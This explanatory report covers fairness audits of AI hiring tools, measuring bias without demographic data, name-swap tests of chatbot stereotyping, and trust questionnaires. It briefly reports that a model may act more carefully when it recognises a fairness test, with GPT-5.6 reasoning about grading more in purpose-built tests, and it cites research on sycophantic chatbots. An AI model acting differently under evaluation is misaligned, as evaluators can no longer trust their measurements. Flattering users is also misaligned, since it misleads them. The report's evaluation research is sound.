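Each job fails the four-fifths rule badly, but the vendor's combined results get a perfect score. The higher selection rate for Black applicants in warehouse jobs doesn't help a Black applicant who wants to work in finance.

In the pymetrics data, many positions with small gaps seem to have diluted a smaller number with serious ones. The gaps did not cancel out neatly, since White applicants faced adverse impact in only four positions after correction, and Black applicants still had the lowest pooled rate.

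Pooling can also make a fair vendor look unfair. Suppose one employer accepts 80% of applicants for a job and another accepts 20%, with no difference by race at either. If 80 of 100 white applicants choose the easier job and 80 of 100 Black applicants choose the harder one, the pooled acceptance rates are 68% and 32%, an impact ratio of 0.47. Results for each job are therefore a better guide to whether a particular hiring tool disadvantages a group. US guidelines also called for analyzing each job separately, although the official example for audits under New York's hiring law appears to pool employers.

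Dividing applicants into finer groups can also change an audit's result. Just over half of Black women applied to at least one position with adverse impact on Black women, while 30.7% of all Black applicants applied to one with adverse impact on Black people. Part of the difference may come from the method, because splitting four racial groups by sex gives eight groups, and the highest of eight selection rates tends to be higher than the highest of four.

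### Why earlier checks of pymetrics found no problem

Researchers at pymetrics had already reported that the Black–white impact ratios of 52 models in use averaged 0.93, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the ratios followed a bell curve, about one model in ten would have been below 0.8. The reassuring average was therefore compatible with what Bommasani and colleagues later found, but a reader who saw only the 0.93 would not have expected that result.

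Pymetrics had also paid for an outside audit, which *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* describes. In the summer of 2020, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues examined the company's source code and the files from seven completed projects. They confirmed that the software applied the four-fifths rule correctly before a model went into use and did not train on applicants' race or sex. They also fed it deliberately skewed data on employees and could not get a biased model past the check. The company paid their university before seeing the results, and the auditors kept the right to publish unfavourable ones.

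The audit covered less than many buyers would have assumed. By agreement, Wilson and colleagues did not question the choice of the four-fifths rule or examine combinations of race and sex. They also did not assess whether the games measured anything relevant to the job or audit the company's yearly checks of models in use. The test they verified ran each new model on a reference group, typically of more than 10,000 past players, with equal numbers from each protected group. Applicants for a particular job may play differently from that group, so a model could pass before launch and still produce adverse impact afterwards.

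Sarah Bana, a researcher on the 2026 study, told Smith in *Q&A* (2026) that buyers tend to accept without question a vendor's claim that its product has been audited. She herself had expected pymetrics to be an example of best practice.

The 2026 study has limits too. The Stanford summary states that the tools "increase racial bias", but the researchers had no record of whom the same employers would have chosen without pymetrics, and those choices might have been more biased. The researchers also could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well, which matters under US law.

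Even an audit that checks each position separately can miss some harm. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If each application had carried an independent 41.8% risk of rejection, the average in the data, the figure would have been about 3%. A more careful baseline, which used each position's own rejection rate, was also significantly lower than the observed rate. The researchers found no such excess in a separate experiment that sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large companies. The excess probably arises because pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so someone who does badly with one employer takes the same results to the next. This would happen even if every position had equal selection rates by race.

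### When the system predicts the wrong thing

*AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes a 2019 study of a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost, and hospitals treated this as a measure of need. Health systems had historically spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Using a closer measure of need would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

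Better prediction would not have solved this. If hospitals spend $1,000 a year on each chronic illness of a white patient and $700 on each chronic illness of a Black patient, and the programme admits anyone with a predicted cost of at least $7,000, a white patient needs seven illnesses to get in and a Black patient needs ten. A model that predicted every cost exactly would be perfectly calibrated and have no false positives or false negatives, so the impossibility result would not apply to it. The programme would still turn away Black patients who were sicker than white patients it admitted. An auditor who checked the model's predictions against costs would pass it, while one who checked them against illness would fail it.

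Audits have since become part of AI regulation, and Ragnedda and Ruiu worry that an audit may give official approval to a badly chosen target. NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk asks organisations to document a system's purpose and decide whether AI is appropriate. Ragnedda and Ruiu want every important audit to go further and state who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered, and why any substitute measure represents the real goal. This would make it much harder to overlook a choice such as using cost as a measure of need, although readers can't tell from a written justification how far the substitute departs from the goal.

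The data behind both COMPAS and pymetrics may be skewed. A new arrest is an imperfect record of a new crime, because it depends on where police look and whom they stop as well as on what people do. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the base rates in the COMPAS table partly reflect policing, and a perfectly calibrated score would reproduce the difference. At pymetrics, a high score means an applicant plays the games much as a client's current employees do. Bana told Smith that those workforces probably weren't very diverse to begin with.

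To check whether a model's prediction target is a good proxy, an auditor needs a separate measure of what the target stands in for. The health-care researchers could compare risk scores with how ill patients were. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how well anyone would do the job, so they could not tell whether the models were picking good workers or just people who resembled the existing staff.

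## How can fairness be measured when race and gender were never recorded?

An auditor needs to know which group each person belongs to in order to compare selection rates, but often nobody has recorded this, as with most pymetrics applicants. The auditor can ask people directly, guess from their names and addresses, or use cryptography to count the people in each group without seeing anyone's answer.

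### Why nobody has the data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, is a large part of why such data is missing there. Article 9 forbids organisations to collect, store or use "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, so a European employer can record them under the ordinary privacy rules. When gender data is missing, the cause is often more ordinary, such as a form that had no question about it.

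The law makes an exception when people consent, but they must do so freely. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) explains why this seldom works in hiring. If a company asks an applicant about her ethnicity, she may fear that she will be rejected if she refuses to answer. The European Data Protection Board, the EU body responsible for applying the GDPR, considers consent unlikely to be free when one side has so much more power. A recruiting company therefore generally cannot rely on consent to monitor fairness. Companies also worry that applicants will find the question intrusive and trust them less.

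Some companies may prefer not to know whether they treat groups differently. If an employer's files show that it interviews one group half as often as another, a rejected applicant's lawyer can ask for those files. An employer that never recorded anyone's race can truthfully say it has no evidence of a racial disparity. Few companies would give this as their reason for not collecting the data, so it is hard to say how much it matters.

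### Who answers when someone asks

Response rates depend heavily on what people are asked to share. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which 24% of people shared their Twitter data but only 6.1% shared data from health apps.

A comparison of selection rates can still be accurate when the response rate is low. Suppose 400 people from group A and 400 from group B apply for a job, and the employer interviews 200 from A and 100 from B. The selection rates are 50% and 25%, so the impact ratio is 0.5. If half of group A and a quarter of group B state their group, and within each group the people interviewed and the people rejected are equally likely to do so, the measured rates will still be about 50% and 25%. Group B's share of the applicant pool will be underestimated and its selection rate will be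 less precise, but the impact ratio will be about right.

The measured disparity becomes biased when willingness to answer depends on both group and result. Suppose half of group A answers regardless of the result, while in group B 60% of those interviewed and only 20% of those rejected answer. The auditor then hears from 100 interviewed and 100 rejected members of group A, and from 60 interviewed and 60 rejected members of group B. Both selection rates appear to be 50%, although group B's true rate is 25%. Giving more weight to answers from rejected applicants, who responded less often overall, would not correct this, because both groups would then appear to be at 37.5%.

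Weighting works when willingness to answer depends only on something the employer has on file for everyone, such as education. He, Baranowska and colleagues think it quite likely in practice that willingness depends on the sensitive trait itself, and the employer cannot tell from the answers alone whether it does. One cautious response is to report every result that the missing answers would allow, but the researchers warn that such ranges may be too wide to act on. In the example, group B's selection rate could be anywhere from 13% to 77%.

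### Guessing from a surname and an address

An auditor who cannot ask can estimate race from public statistics. The usual American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts with the racial make-up of people who have a given surname and adjusts it for where the person lives. US regulators have used it to examine car loans, because lenders generally do not record those borrowers' race. With two groups, the formula is:

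P(A | surname, area) = P(A | surname) × P(area | A) / [P(A | surname) × P(area | A) + P(B | surname) × P(area | B)]

Here P(A | surname) is the share of people with that surname who belong to group A, and P(area | A) is the share of group A who live in that area. Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group A and 40% to group B, and her neighbourhood is home to 0.1% of group A and 0.4% of group B. Multiplying gives 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0006 for A and 0.4 × 0.004 = 0.0016 for B. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.0022, gives a 27% chance that she belongs to A and a 73% chance that she belongs to B, although A was more likely based on her surname alone.

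The formula assumes that, within each group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. This fails if, say, recent immigrants share certain surnames and settle in the same few districts.

If the mistakes a method makes in inferring race or gender are unrelated to the outcome, they make a disparity look smaller. Suppose two groups of equal size, A and B, have selection rates of 50% and 25%, and the method puts one in five people from each group in the other. The people it labels A will have a selection rate of 45%, and those it labels B a rate of 30%. The measured impact ratio will then be 0.67, but the real one is 0.5.

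Mistakes can also exaggerate a disparity, because the people labelled correctly may not be typical of their group. Suppose a bank approves 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 32 of 100 from group B. Half of the group B applicants live in poorer neighbourhoods where most people belong to group B, and the bank approves 10 of those 50. The other half live in mixed areas, and the bank approves 22 of them. Suppose also that a method based on home address correctly labels the group B applicants in the poorer neighbourhoods but labels those in mixed areas as group A. The measured approval rates will be 48% for A and 20% for B, a gap of 28 percentage points instead of 18.

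*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) used location to guess race in a public set of US mortgage applications and found errors in both directions. Assigning people to a group whenever their probability of belonging to it passed a cutoff generally overstated the disparity, by an amount that varied a lot with the cutoff. Splitting each person between the groups, so that someone with a 27% chance of being in A and a 73% chance of being in B counts as 0.27 of a person in A and 0.73 in B, tended to understate it. An auditor can't tell how far off a proxy is without a sample of people who have stated their race.

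### Counting a group without seeing its members

Secure multi-party computation lets two or more organisations calculate a result from data that none of them can read. Its simplest building block is additive secret sharing, which splits each number into pieces that are meaningless on their own.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla apply for a job. Each applicant has a code, which is 1 for members of group B and 0 for everyone else. The first of two servers belongs to the employer and the second to an independent organisation. For each applicant, a program draws a random number from 0 to 99 and adds it to the code. It sends the last two digits of the sum to the first server and 100 minus the random number to the second, then deletes the code and the random number.

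| | Code | Random number | First server holds | Second server holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 37 | 38 | 63 |
| Ben | 0 | 82 | 82 | 18 |
| Carla | 1 | 15 | 16 | 85 |
| Total, last two digits | 2 | | 36 | 66 |

The employer's server holds 38 for Ana. That could be 1 plus a random 37 or 0 plus a random 38, and both random numbers were equally likely, so the employer learns nothing about her. Each server adds up its own column and shares only the total. The two totals, 36 and 66, add up to 102, and the last two digits show that two of the three applicants belong to group B.

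Selection rates work the same way. If the employer interviews Ana and Ben, each server adds up only those two rows, and the totals are 20 and 81. The sum is 101, so one of the two people interviewed belongs to group B. Group B's selection rate is therefore one in two, although neither server's data shows who belongs to the group. Real systems use far larger numbers and need extra steps to handle several groups or more complicated measures.

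The protection fails if the two organisations combine their columns. A total can also reveal someone's group if it covers too few people. If the employer had interviewed only Ana, a total of 1 would have revealed hers, so a well-designed system would withhold totals that cover very few people.

The Boston Women's Workforce Council already uses secure multi-party computation to measure pay gaps by sex and race without any employer handing over its payroll. The main alternative, differential privacy, adds random noise to published totals so that they reveal little about any one person. The noise can obscure the result when numbers are small, which is why He, Baranowska and colleagues prefer secure computation for hiring. However, secure computation hides only the input data, so an exact total might still reveal information about individuals, a risk that differential privacy limits.

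### A trial on 1.8 million job applications

Between 2024 and 2025, He, Baranowska and colleagues designed a complete monitoring system for hiring. The team included computer scientists, lawyers and staff of InfoJobs, a Spanish employment platform with over 10 million candidates and 60,000 active companies.

One proposed solution to the consent problem is for a trusted third party, such as a research centre or a charity, to ask applicants for their demographic data after they learn the result of their application. The employer takes no part in the collection. The third party splits each answer into two shares, sends one to the employer and deletes the original. It also creates a dummy share for everyone who declines, so the employer cannot tell who answered. The two organisations then calculate the fairness measures together, and a dashboard shows the results by job, job title and company.

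The third party sees each answer before splitting it, so applicants have to trust it to delete the original. The design also assumes that both organisations follow the procedure and never combine their shares.

InfoJobs staff ran the system on 1,778,532 applications from 687,638 people for 8,429 jobs, and it finished in about 46 minutes. In a separate test on invented data, the results matched an ordinary calculation almost exactly. But the trial used only age and gender, which candidates had already given the platform voluntarily and which Article 9 does not cover, and the company simulated the third party internally. The trial therefore shows that the computation is practical at scale, but not that an outside organisation would take on the role or that applicants would tell it their ethnicity.

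Even with good technology, many jobs would have too few answers for a reliable measurement. The average job in the trial drew 211 applications. If 40% of applicants answered and a tenth of those belonged to a minority, the system would have data on about eight minority applicants. A measured selection rate of 25% for this group would have a margin of error of roughly 30 percentage points. The designers want the dashboard to show such margins and a recommended minimum number of candidates.

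A data scientist built the system in about five months with help from colleagues. Most of the work went into combining data from different sources and designing the dashboard. The team found it harder to help people interpret the results. In one example, women made up 39% of the applicants for a job, which was below the platform's average of 43% but above the 35% for similar jobs, so whether the figure looked good or bad depended on the comparison.

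Some fairness measures require knowing which applicants were qualified, but there were too many applicants to judge by hand, and using the platform's own matching scores could build its bias into the test. The team also could not agree on a legally sound threshold for automatic alerts. European law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule, and courts judge each case on its circumstances. The designers therefore treat a large gap as a reason to investigate, not as proof of discrimination.

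### Would applicants take part?

He, Jahangirirad and colleagues surveyed 833 job seekers in European countries where the GDPR applies, and analysed 795 responses. They first explained how biased hiring systems and secure computation work, and participants had to answer three questions about the explanation correctly to continue. Each participant then made five choices between two versions of a monitoring scheme, and could reject both. The versions differed in seven features, including who stored the data and what donors received. Participants also ranked the features by importance and rated the options for each one. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (least acceptable) to 100 (most acceptable).

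| Feature | Option | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Anonymisation and encryption | 76 |
| | The same, with data split between organisations | 86 |
| Who stores the data | Research centre | 77 |
| | Non-profit organisation | 73 |
| | Specialised company | 57 |
| Who runs the monitoring | Auditors and regulators | 74 |
| | Companies that develop hiring systems | 64 |
| Payment | None | 40 |
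| | $1 gift card | 59 |
| | $5 gift card | 80 |

The ratings support the basic design, in which data is split between organisations and a research centre or charity acts as the third party. Participants ranked payment as the least important feature, yet it influenced their choices more than any other. A $5 payment might therefore raise response rates considerably, but it might also fill the sample with people who need the money. A large enough payment could also cast doubt on whether participants consented freely.

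Participants gave the donation scheme an average rating of 67 when it collected only demographic data and 75 when it also collected hiring decisions and qualifications. The researchers suggest that people saw more point in donating when their data could be more useful for improving fairness.

None of these figures predicts a response rate, because nobody in the survey donated any data. The participants belonged to a paid research panel, three-quarters of them had been to university, and they had just read an explanation of why the data mattered. An applicant who has just been rejected may be much less patient with such a request.

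### What European law now allows

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, to look for bias. The original Article 10(5) therefore let them use special-category data, such as ethnicity, to do this when strictly necessary. As He, Baranowska and colleagues read it, this permission covered only the data used to train, validate and test a system. On that reading, a provider could check a hiring tool's test data by ethnicity before selling it, but would need another legal basis to check the ethnicity of applicants the tool rejected a year later.

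In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the AI omnibus, a set of changes to the Act that would extend the exception to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk. He, Baranowska and colleagues concluded that the proposal still did not cover monitoring of live outputs. They wrote before the negotiations ended, and their conclusion is less certain under the final text, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The regulation deletes Article 10(5) and puts the exception in a new Article 4a, which has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

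For providers of high-risk systems, their reading still looks right. Article 4a(1) ties the exception to the duties in Article 10(2)(f) and (g), which concern bias in data sets. Article 4a(2), which covers deployers of high-risk systems and everyone working with other systems, does not mention data sets. It allows processing that is strictly necessary to detect and correct biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". On its plain wording, Article 4a(2) could allow an employer to use such processing to check the results of a hiring tool in use.

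The official explanation in recital 9 supports both readings. It says deployers' actions can cause bias, which would be hard to detect without looking at a system in use. But it also says the "same limitations" apply as under Article 10(5), so a lawyer could argue that the restriction to data sets still applies. If the plain wording prevails, an employer using a hiring tool will have a clearer right to check the tool's results by ethnicity than the company that built it.

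Either way, the company must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, so monthly checks might require new data each time. It also cannot give other parties access to the data, which could prevent an employer from sharing its records with an outside auditor. The trial's design avoids relying on this exception because applicants consent to the third party's use of their data.

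The exception rests on a "substantial public interest" rather than consent, but it does not require applicants to answer. Article 4a(2) also does not require anyone to look for bias. The Act's main duties for high-risk hiring systems start only on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

### Does collecting the data protect people or endanger them?

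The case for collecting data on race and gender is that discrimination is very hard to prove or correct when nobody can measure it. ProPublica could compare COMPAS's error rates by race only because it had each defendant's race. Recital 9 gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits and licences, which can exclude a group from a service even though the law doesn't class the tools as high-risk.

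*The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by the digital rights network EDRi, Amnesty International, Access Now and others, argues that Article 4a is itself a danger. A record of people's religion or ethnicity is as useful to someone who wants to discriminate as it is to an auditor. The safeguards include pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes, but the paper cites research showing that advanced AI tools can easily identify people in such data. It adds that systems outside the high-risk category are exempt from most of the Act's requirements, so regulators will find it harder to spot misuse. More broadly, the groups fear that AI companies will come to treat the use of sensitive data as normal. A separate proposal, the Data Omnibus, could add further exceptions for AI development.

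Europe's data protection authorities supported the extension in principle but wanted clear limits on its use for lower-risk systems, according to the law firm Matheson. They also asked for the word "strictly" to be reinstated, because the Commission's draft had relaxed the standard to "necessary and proportionate". The Council and the European Parliament restored it.

The people the data describe may be less worried than EDRi. In the survey, non-white participants rated ordinary anonymisation and encryption 80 on average, compared with 74 among white participants, and were also more willing to let the developers of hiring systems run the monitoring. But participants were rating a voluntary scheme, whereas Article 4a does not depend on consent.

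EDRi's objections are strongest when a company keeps readable records itself, and much weaker when the data exist only in split form, as shares held by separate organisations. Article 4a requires "state-of-the-art" privacy measures, but it does not specifically require secure computation or require deployers to publish the disparities they find. An applicant who discloses her ethnicity takes a risk however well the company protects that information, and she gains little if the company can keep the result to itself.

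## How can a chatbot's fairness to its own users be tested?

Evaluators can test a chatbot's fairness to its users without knowing anyone's race or sex. They can invent users who differ only in name, much as Bertrand and Mullainathan did with job applicants. OpenAI has run this kind of test on millions of real ChatGPT requests. The results are fairly reassuring about the effect of names, but names are only a small part of what can make a chatbot more useful to some people than to others.

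### Why selection rates don't fit a conversation

A chatbot answers nearly all of its users instead of choosing among them, so the closest thing to a rejection is a refusal. Evaluators can compare refusal rates between groups, but a chatbot could refuse men and women equally often and still give women vaguer advice.

Comparing the answers that real users receive is also misleading, because groups ask for different things. If one group mostly asks for emails and another for computer code, the second will get longer answers even from a chatbot that ignores who is asking. A counterfactual test avoids this problem by keeping the request the same.

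### Replaying real requests under different names

Eloundou and colleagues started with a list of names typical of each group they wanted to compare, such as women and men, with no name on both lists. They had the chatbot answer the first message of a real conversation once for each list, changing only the user's name, which they picked at random from that list. ChatGPT can remember a name from an earlier conversation unless the user has turned memory off, so the request doesn't have to include it.

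GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, then reads both answers and judges whether the difference between them reflects a harmful stereotype. For example, one answer might suggest nursing to Amanda and the other medicine to John. GPT-4o isn't told which answer went to whom, so it can't assume that Amanda got the worse one.

Because John will sometimes get the nursing answer by luck, the researchers looked for stereotyping beyond what chance would produce. In simplified form:

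stereotype rate = share of pairs that fit a stereotype − share of pairs that reverse it

If 60 of 10,000 pairs fit a stereotype and 50 reverse it, the rate is 0.6% − 0.5% = 0.1%. If names had no effect, the two shares would be about equal and the rate would be close to zero.

The researchers also compared the quality of the answers and had GPT-4o describe in ordinary language how answers tended to differ between groups. These descriptions can reveal differences that nobody had thought to measure.

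The study covered six models and 66 tasks in nine domains. It compared two genders and four racial or ethnic groups (Black, Asian, Hispanic and white). Measuring something this rare takes many requests.

### How the researchers avoided reading private chats

Real requests are good test material, but they are private, so OpenAI had GPT-4o read the transcripts and report only the overall trends. Anthropic's Clio takes a similar approach. To check GPT-4o's judgement, OpenAI asked human raters to score publicly available chats that GPT-4o had also scored.

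Under this design, nobody could check the private answers for stereotypes GPT-4o had missed, so the researchers had to assume that its judgments are as accurate for private chats as for public ones. This is plausible but not certain, because people whose chats are public may have asked about less sensitive subjects. OpenAI published the instructions it gave GPT-4o, and outsiders can use them to repeat the test on public requests.

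### Where the 0.1% comes from

OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), the company's summary of the study, gives the widely quoted figure that names led to harmful stereotypes in around 0.1% of cases overall. In some domains, the rate reached up to around 1% for older models. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest rates, while newer models stayed below 1% on every task. Open-ended tasks with long answers produced the most stereotypes, and "Write a story" produced more than any other task. Accuracy was about the same regardless of the name. Eloundou and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which developers reward good answers, greatly reduced the biases.

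OpenAI also reported that less than 1% of name-based differences reflected a harmful stereotype. If this figure and the 0.1% describe the same requests, names changed the answer in roughly one case in ten or more, and GPT-4o classified nearly all of those changes as harmless. Some were changes in tone, level of detail or complexity of language. Stories for users with female-sounding names more often had female main characters, which only some users would welcome. The 0.1% therefore depends heavily on which differences GPT-4o classified as harmful.

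### What one in a thousand means in practice

ChatGPT knows the user's name in about 15% of conversations, according to Eloundou and colleagues. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, that would be 15 million. If 0.1% of those produced an extra stereotyped answer, there would be about 15,000 a day, or roughly 5.5 million a year. But someone who had three conversations a day in which the chatbot knew their name would get only about one such answer a year, and could not recognise a pattern from it.

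The rate also gives the same weight to a fairy tale about a helpless princess and to advice that steers a student away from medicine. *HALF* (2025), a framework for comparing the fairness of language models, instead weights bias by the harm it could do. Severe harms get a weight of three, and moderate ones, as in education, get two. General-purpose chatbots get one, on the grounds that their users usually have other sources of information and understand the system's limits.

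That seems right for fairy tales but wrong for someone who asks the same chatbot whether she qualifies for a benefit, receives a wrong answer and never checks it. Weighting each task separately, rather than the whole product, would handle both cases, and OpenAI's breakdown into 66 tasks would make this fairly easy.

### Can one language model judge another?

GPT-4o was judging closely related models, including GPT-4o-mini. If GPT-4o learned the same stereotypes from similar training text, it might fail to flag a response that suggests nursing to Amanda, and the chatbot would look fairer than it is.

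The main defense of using GPT-4o as a judge is that it agreed with human raters more than 90% of the time on gender. This is encouraging, but agreement can be high simply because stereotypes are rare. In a sample where 5% of pairs contain one, a judge that never found any would still agree with accurate human raters 95% of the time. A more informative figure is the share of human-flagged pairs that the judge also flags. If GPT-4o detects only half of the real cases, a measured rate of 0.1% means a true rate of about 0.2%. Random false alarms matter less because GPT-4o isn't told who received which answer, so they should fall equally on both sides of the subtraction and cancel out.

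The result for race is weaker because GPT-4o agreed with human raters less often about racial stereotypes than about gender stereotypes. It also found fewer racial stereotypes, which may mean that ChatGPT stereotypes less by race or that GPT-4o is worse at noticing when it does. OpenAI acknowledged that it needed to make GPT-4o's judgments more accurate and define harmful stereotypes better.

Eloundou and colleagues also tried Meta's Llama and Anthropic's Claude as judges. Using another company's model guards against quirks specific to OpenAI's models, but not against stereotypes that all the models learned from similar text. Human raters from the groups concerned would be a better check, at least on public chats.

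### What a chatbot can infer without a name

ChatGPT doesn't have the user's name in the other 85% of conversations, but it always has a sample of the user's writing. A name test can therefore miss a large gap in quality. Suppose a chatbot answers 90% of questions correctly when the English is fluent and 80% when it is not, whatever the user's name. If 10% of group A and 50% of group B write in non-fluent English, group A will get correct answers 89% of the time and group B 85%, but a name test would show no difference.

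Poole-Dayan and colleagues, cited by Eloundou and colleagues, found that language models performed worse for users with weaker English. Names are still a sensible place to start, because an evaluator can change the user's name without changing the request. Dialect is harder to test because rewriting a question in African American English changes the question itself, so speakers of the dialect would have to confirm that both versions mean the same thing. If the question has a known correct answer, the evaluator can then compare the accuracy of the chatbot's answers directly, without needing a model to judge stereotypes.

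*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* (2025) describes a test that searches for bias. It starts with questions that state a trait, such as the user's sex, and can also generate versions that only hint at it, such as through a first name. A language model scores the answers, giving a high score only if the chatbot answered the question and showed a bias that the user had not asked for and that was irrelevant to the question. The program then uses the scores to alter its questions and explore new subjects. Parental care was one subject where bias was more likely when the test compared the sexes.

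This kind of search can find weaknesses that a random sample of requests would probably miss. But because it targets questions that provoke bias, its results can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users encounter it. An evaluator who wants to know both where a chatbot is biased and how often this affects people needs both a search and a replay of real requests.

Political opinions are another cue, and users often reveal them in how they phrase a question. OpenAI separately tests for political bias with about 500 prompts, some neutral and some provocative. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*, the test checks, among other things, whether the chatbot dismisses the user's viewpoint or amplifies it. Either could be unfair to the user, though amplifying a view may feel like good service.

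Voice and images raise similar problems. OpenAI has compared how well GPT-4o recognises speech from different groups of speakers. Raman and colleagues note that models for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, are often more accurate on lighter skin. If an assistant that accepts photographs had the same weakness, two people could ask the same question about a mole and get advice of very different quality, and a test that only changes users' names would not detect the difference.

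### Remembered details and long conversations

Chatbots that remember more than a name are harder to test, because some remembered details ought to change the answer. For example, a chatbot should take account of a nut allergy when suggesting a recipe, but not of a user's religion when giving advice about a mortgage. An evaluator has to decide which differences would be legitimate before swapping one stored detail for another. Outsiders also need to know what the chatbot stores and uses, so it would help if deployers disclosed information about personalisation, as Raman and colleagues argue they should.

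Eloundou and colleagues had a good reason to replay only first messages in their 2024 study. A first message often makes sense by itself, while later ones may depend on what the chatbot has already said. If Amanda gets a simpler first answer than John, she may ask a simpler follow-up question, and by the tenth message they could be having quite different conversations. No single message would be a fair test for both. But this drift may itself be unfair, and a test of first messages can't detect it.

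One way around this is to have a language model play the user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a more recent model, describes simulated users who hold extended conversations with the chatbot about mental health. An evaluator could give these users different names or backgrounds and compare how the conversations end. The results would depend on how realistically the simulated users behave, and their behavior might reflect stereotypes about the people they represent.

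### When equal answers are not equally useful

A name test measures differences between users, so it can't detect a stereotype that everyone receives. If Amanda and John both get a story in which every doctor is a man, the test records no difference.

The same answer can also help one user more than another. A correct explanation of a tax rule, written for a graduate, is of little use to someone who struggles to read it. Raman and colleagues mention AI learning tools that fill gaps in underfunded schools, although the tools' effect on learning is questionable. Two pupils might get the same flawed explanation of fractions, and the one with a teacher on hand would be more likely to learn that it was wrong. To measure this inequality, an evaluator has to check what users understood or managed to do, as well as what the chatbot wrote.

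An evaluator could also err by treating every difference between responses as unfair. A chatbot could then pass by ignoring a user's request for simpler language. OpenAI avoids this problem by counting only differences that reflect harmful stereotypes, but this requires a judge to decide what is harmful.

### What OpenAI has published since

In 2024 OpenAI said the method had become part of its standard evaluations and would inform decisions about releasing future models. OpenAI still used a version of it in the system card for GPT-5.6, which came out in 2026. The simulated user gives a name such as Ashley, the chatbot greets her by name, and she then asks for something such as a fairy tale.

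| | 2024 study | GPT-5.6 system card |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Millions of real ones | Over 600 deliberately difficult ones |
| Groups | Two genders, four races or ethnicities | Male and female names |
| Judge | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| Published result | Stereotype rates by model, domain and task | An overall score for each model, divided by 10 |

OpenAI chose the newer requests because they often led GPT-4o-mini to give biased answers. It considers them about ten times as hard as ordinary traffic, so it divides the score by ten. A model that scored 1% would have a published score of 0.1%. But the right divisor may vary between models. If that model's bias were only three times as common on these requests as on ordinary ones, its rate in everyday use would be about 0.33%. Requests that exposed GPT-4o-mini's weaknesses may also miss those of newer models.

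The smaller test is easier to repeat, and keeping the same judge makes models easier to compare. But real traffic has another advantage, because a model that recognises a fairness test might be more careful than usual. When OpenAI replayed samples of real use, GPT-5.6 almost never reasoned about how it would be graded. It did so considerably more in some purpose-built tests.

None of the twelve main sections in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, is about bias or fairness. OpenAI may still run the name test internally, but readers can't use the card to compare Astra with GPT-5.6 on that test. Outside researchers can run their own tests. *HALF*, for example, compared eight models, including Claude 4 and GPT-4.1, on 12 datasets meant to resemble real use. But outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private traffic, so they would need OpenAI's cooperation to estimate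 how often its users encounter these stereotypes.

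## How is user trust measured, and what do the measures miss?

Fairness tests are based on a system's outputs, while measuring trust involves studying the people who use it. Researchers ask users what they think of a system or record how they respond to its advice. The two methods often give different results, and a product can score well on trust while leaving its users worse off.

### What trust questionnaires ask

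A trust questionnaire asks people how much they agree with statements about a system, or how well certain words describe it, and combines the answers into a score. Some questionnaires cover automation in general and others only AI. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds. The Trust of Automated Systems Test asks whether users understand a system and whether they think it performs well. The newer Trust in AI Scale has 30 items on qualities such as ability, integrity and transparency.

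The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust separates belief in a system's competence from belief in its character. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used it to study flattery by chatbots, and the study's 2025 preprint lists the measure's ten items. Four cover performance, namely whether the system is dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous. The other six cover character, namely whether it is truthful, considerate, genuine and moral, and has integrity and goodwill. A user could reasonably call a calculator dependable, but it is less clear what someone means by rating its goodwill.

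The idea of measuring trust in machines came from research on people who operate automated equipment at work. According to Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, researchers have since extended it to medical diagnosis, law enforcement and chatbots without checking that its assumptions still hold. The usual statistical check on a trust scale is internal consistency, which is high when people who agree with one item also tend to agree with the others. The Trust in AI Scale scored 0.93 out of 1 at the end of the study by Ventura and colleagues, but internal consistency doesn't measure whether a system deserves the trust people report.

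The same study shows that such a score may depend very little on the system's performance. The researchers asked 418 people in the UK to assess 15 predictions from an AI that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Each person saw one of five sets of cases, which differed in how often the AI was right. They rated their trust in each prediction and completed the Trust in AI Scale before and after the task. The set they saw explained 6.4% of the variation in the case-by-case ratings but only 0.2% of the variation in the final scale scores. People's inclination to trust AI before they heard of this system was a better predictor of the scale score. Participants never learned which predictions were correct, so they had little evidence for judging the system, but a patient using such an app at home would be in the same position.

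The case-by-case ratings had a different weakness. Participants separately rated how much they trusted each prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate it was, and the three ratings were almost interchangeable, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.93. People filling in a questionnaire may not make the distinction that researchers draw between trust and trustworthiness.

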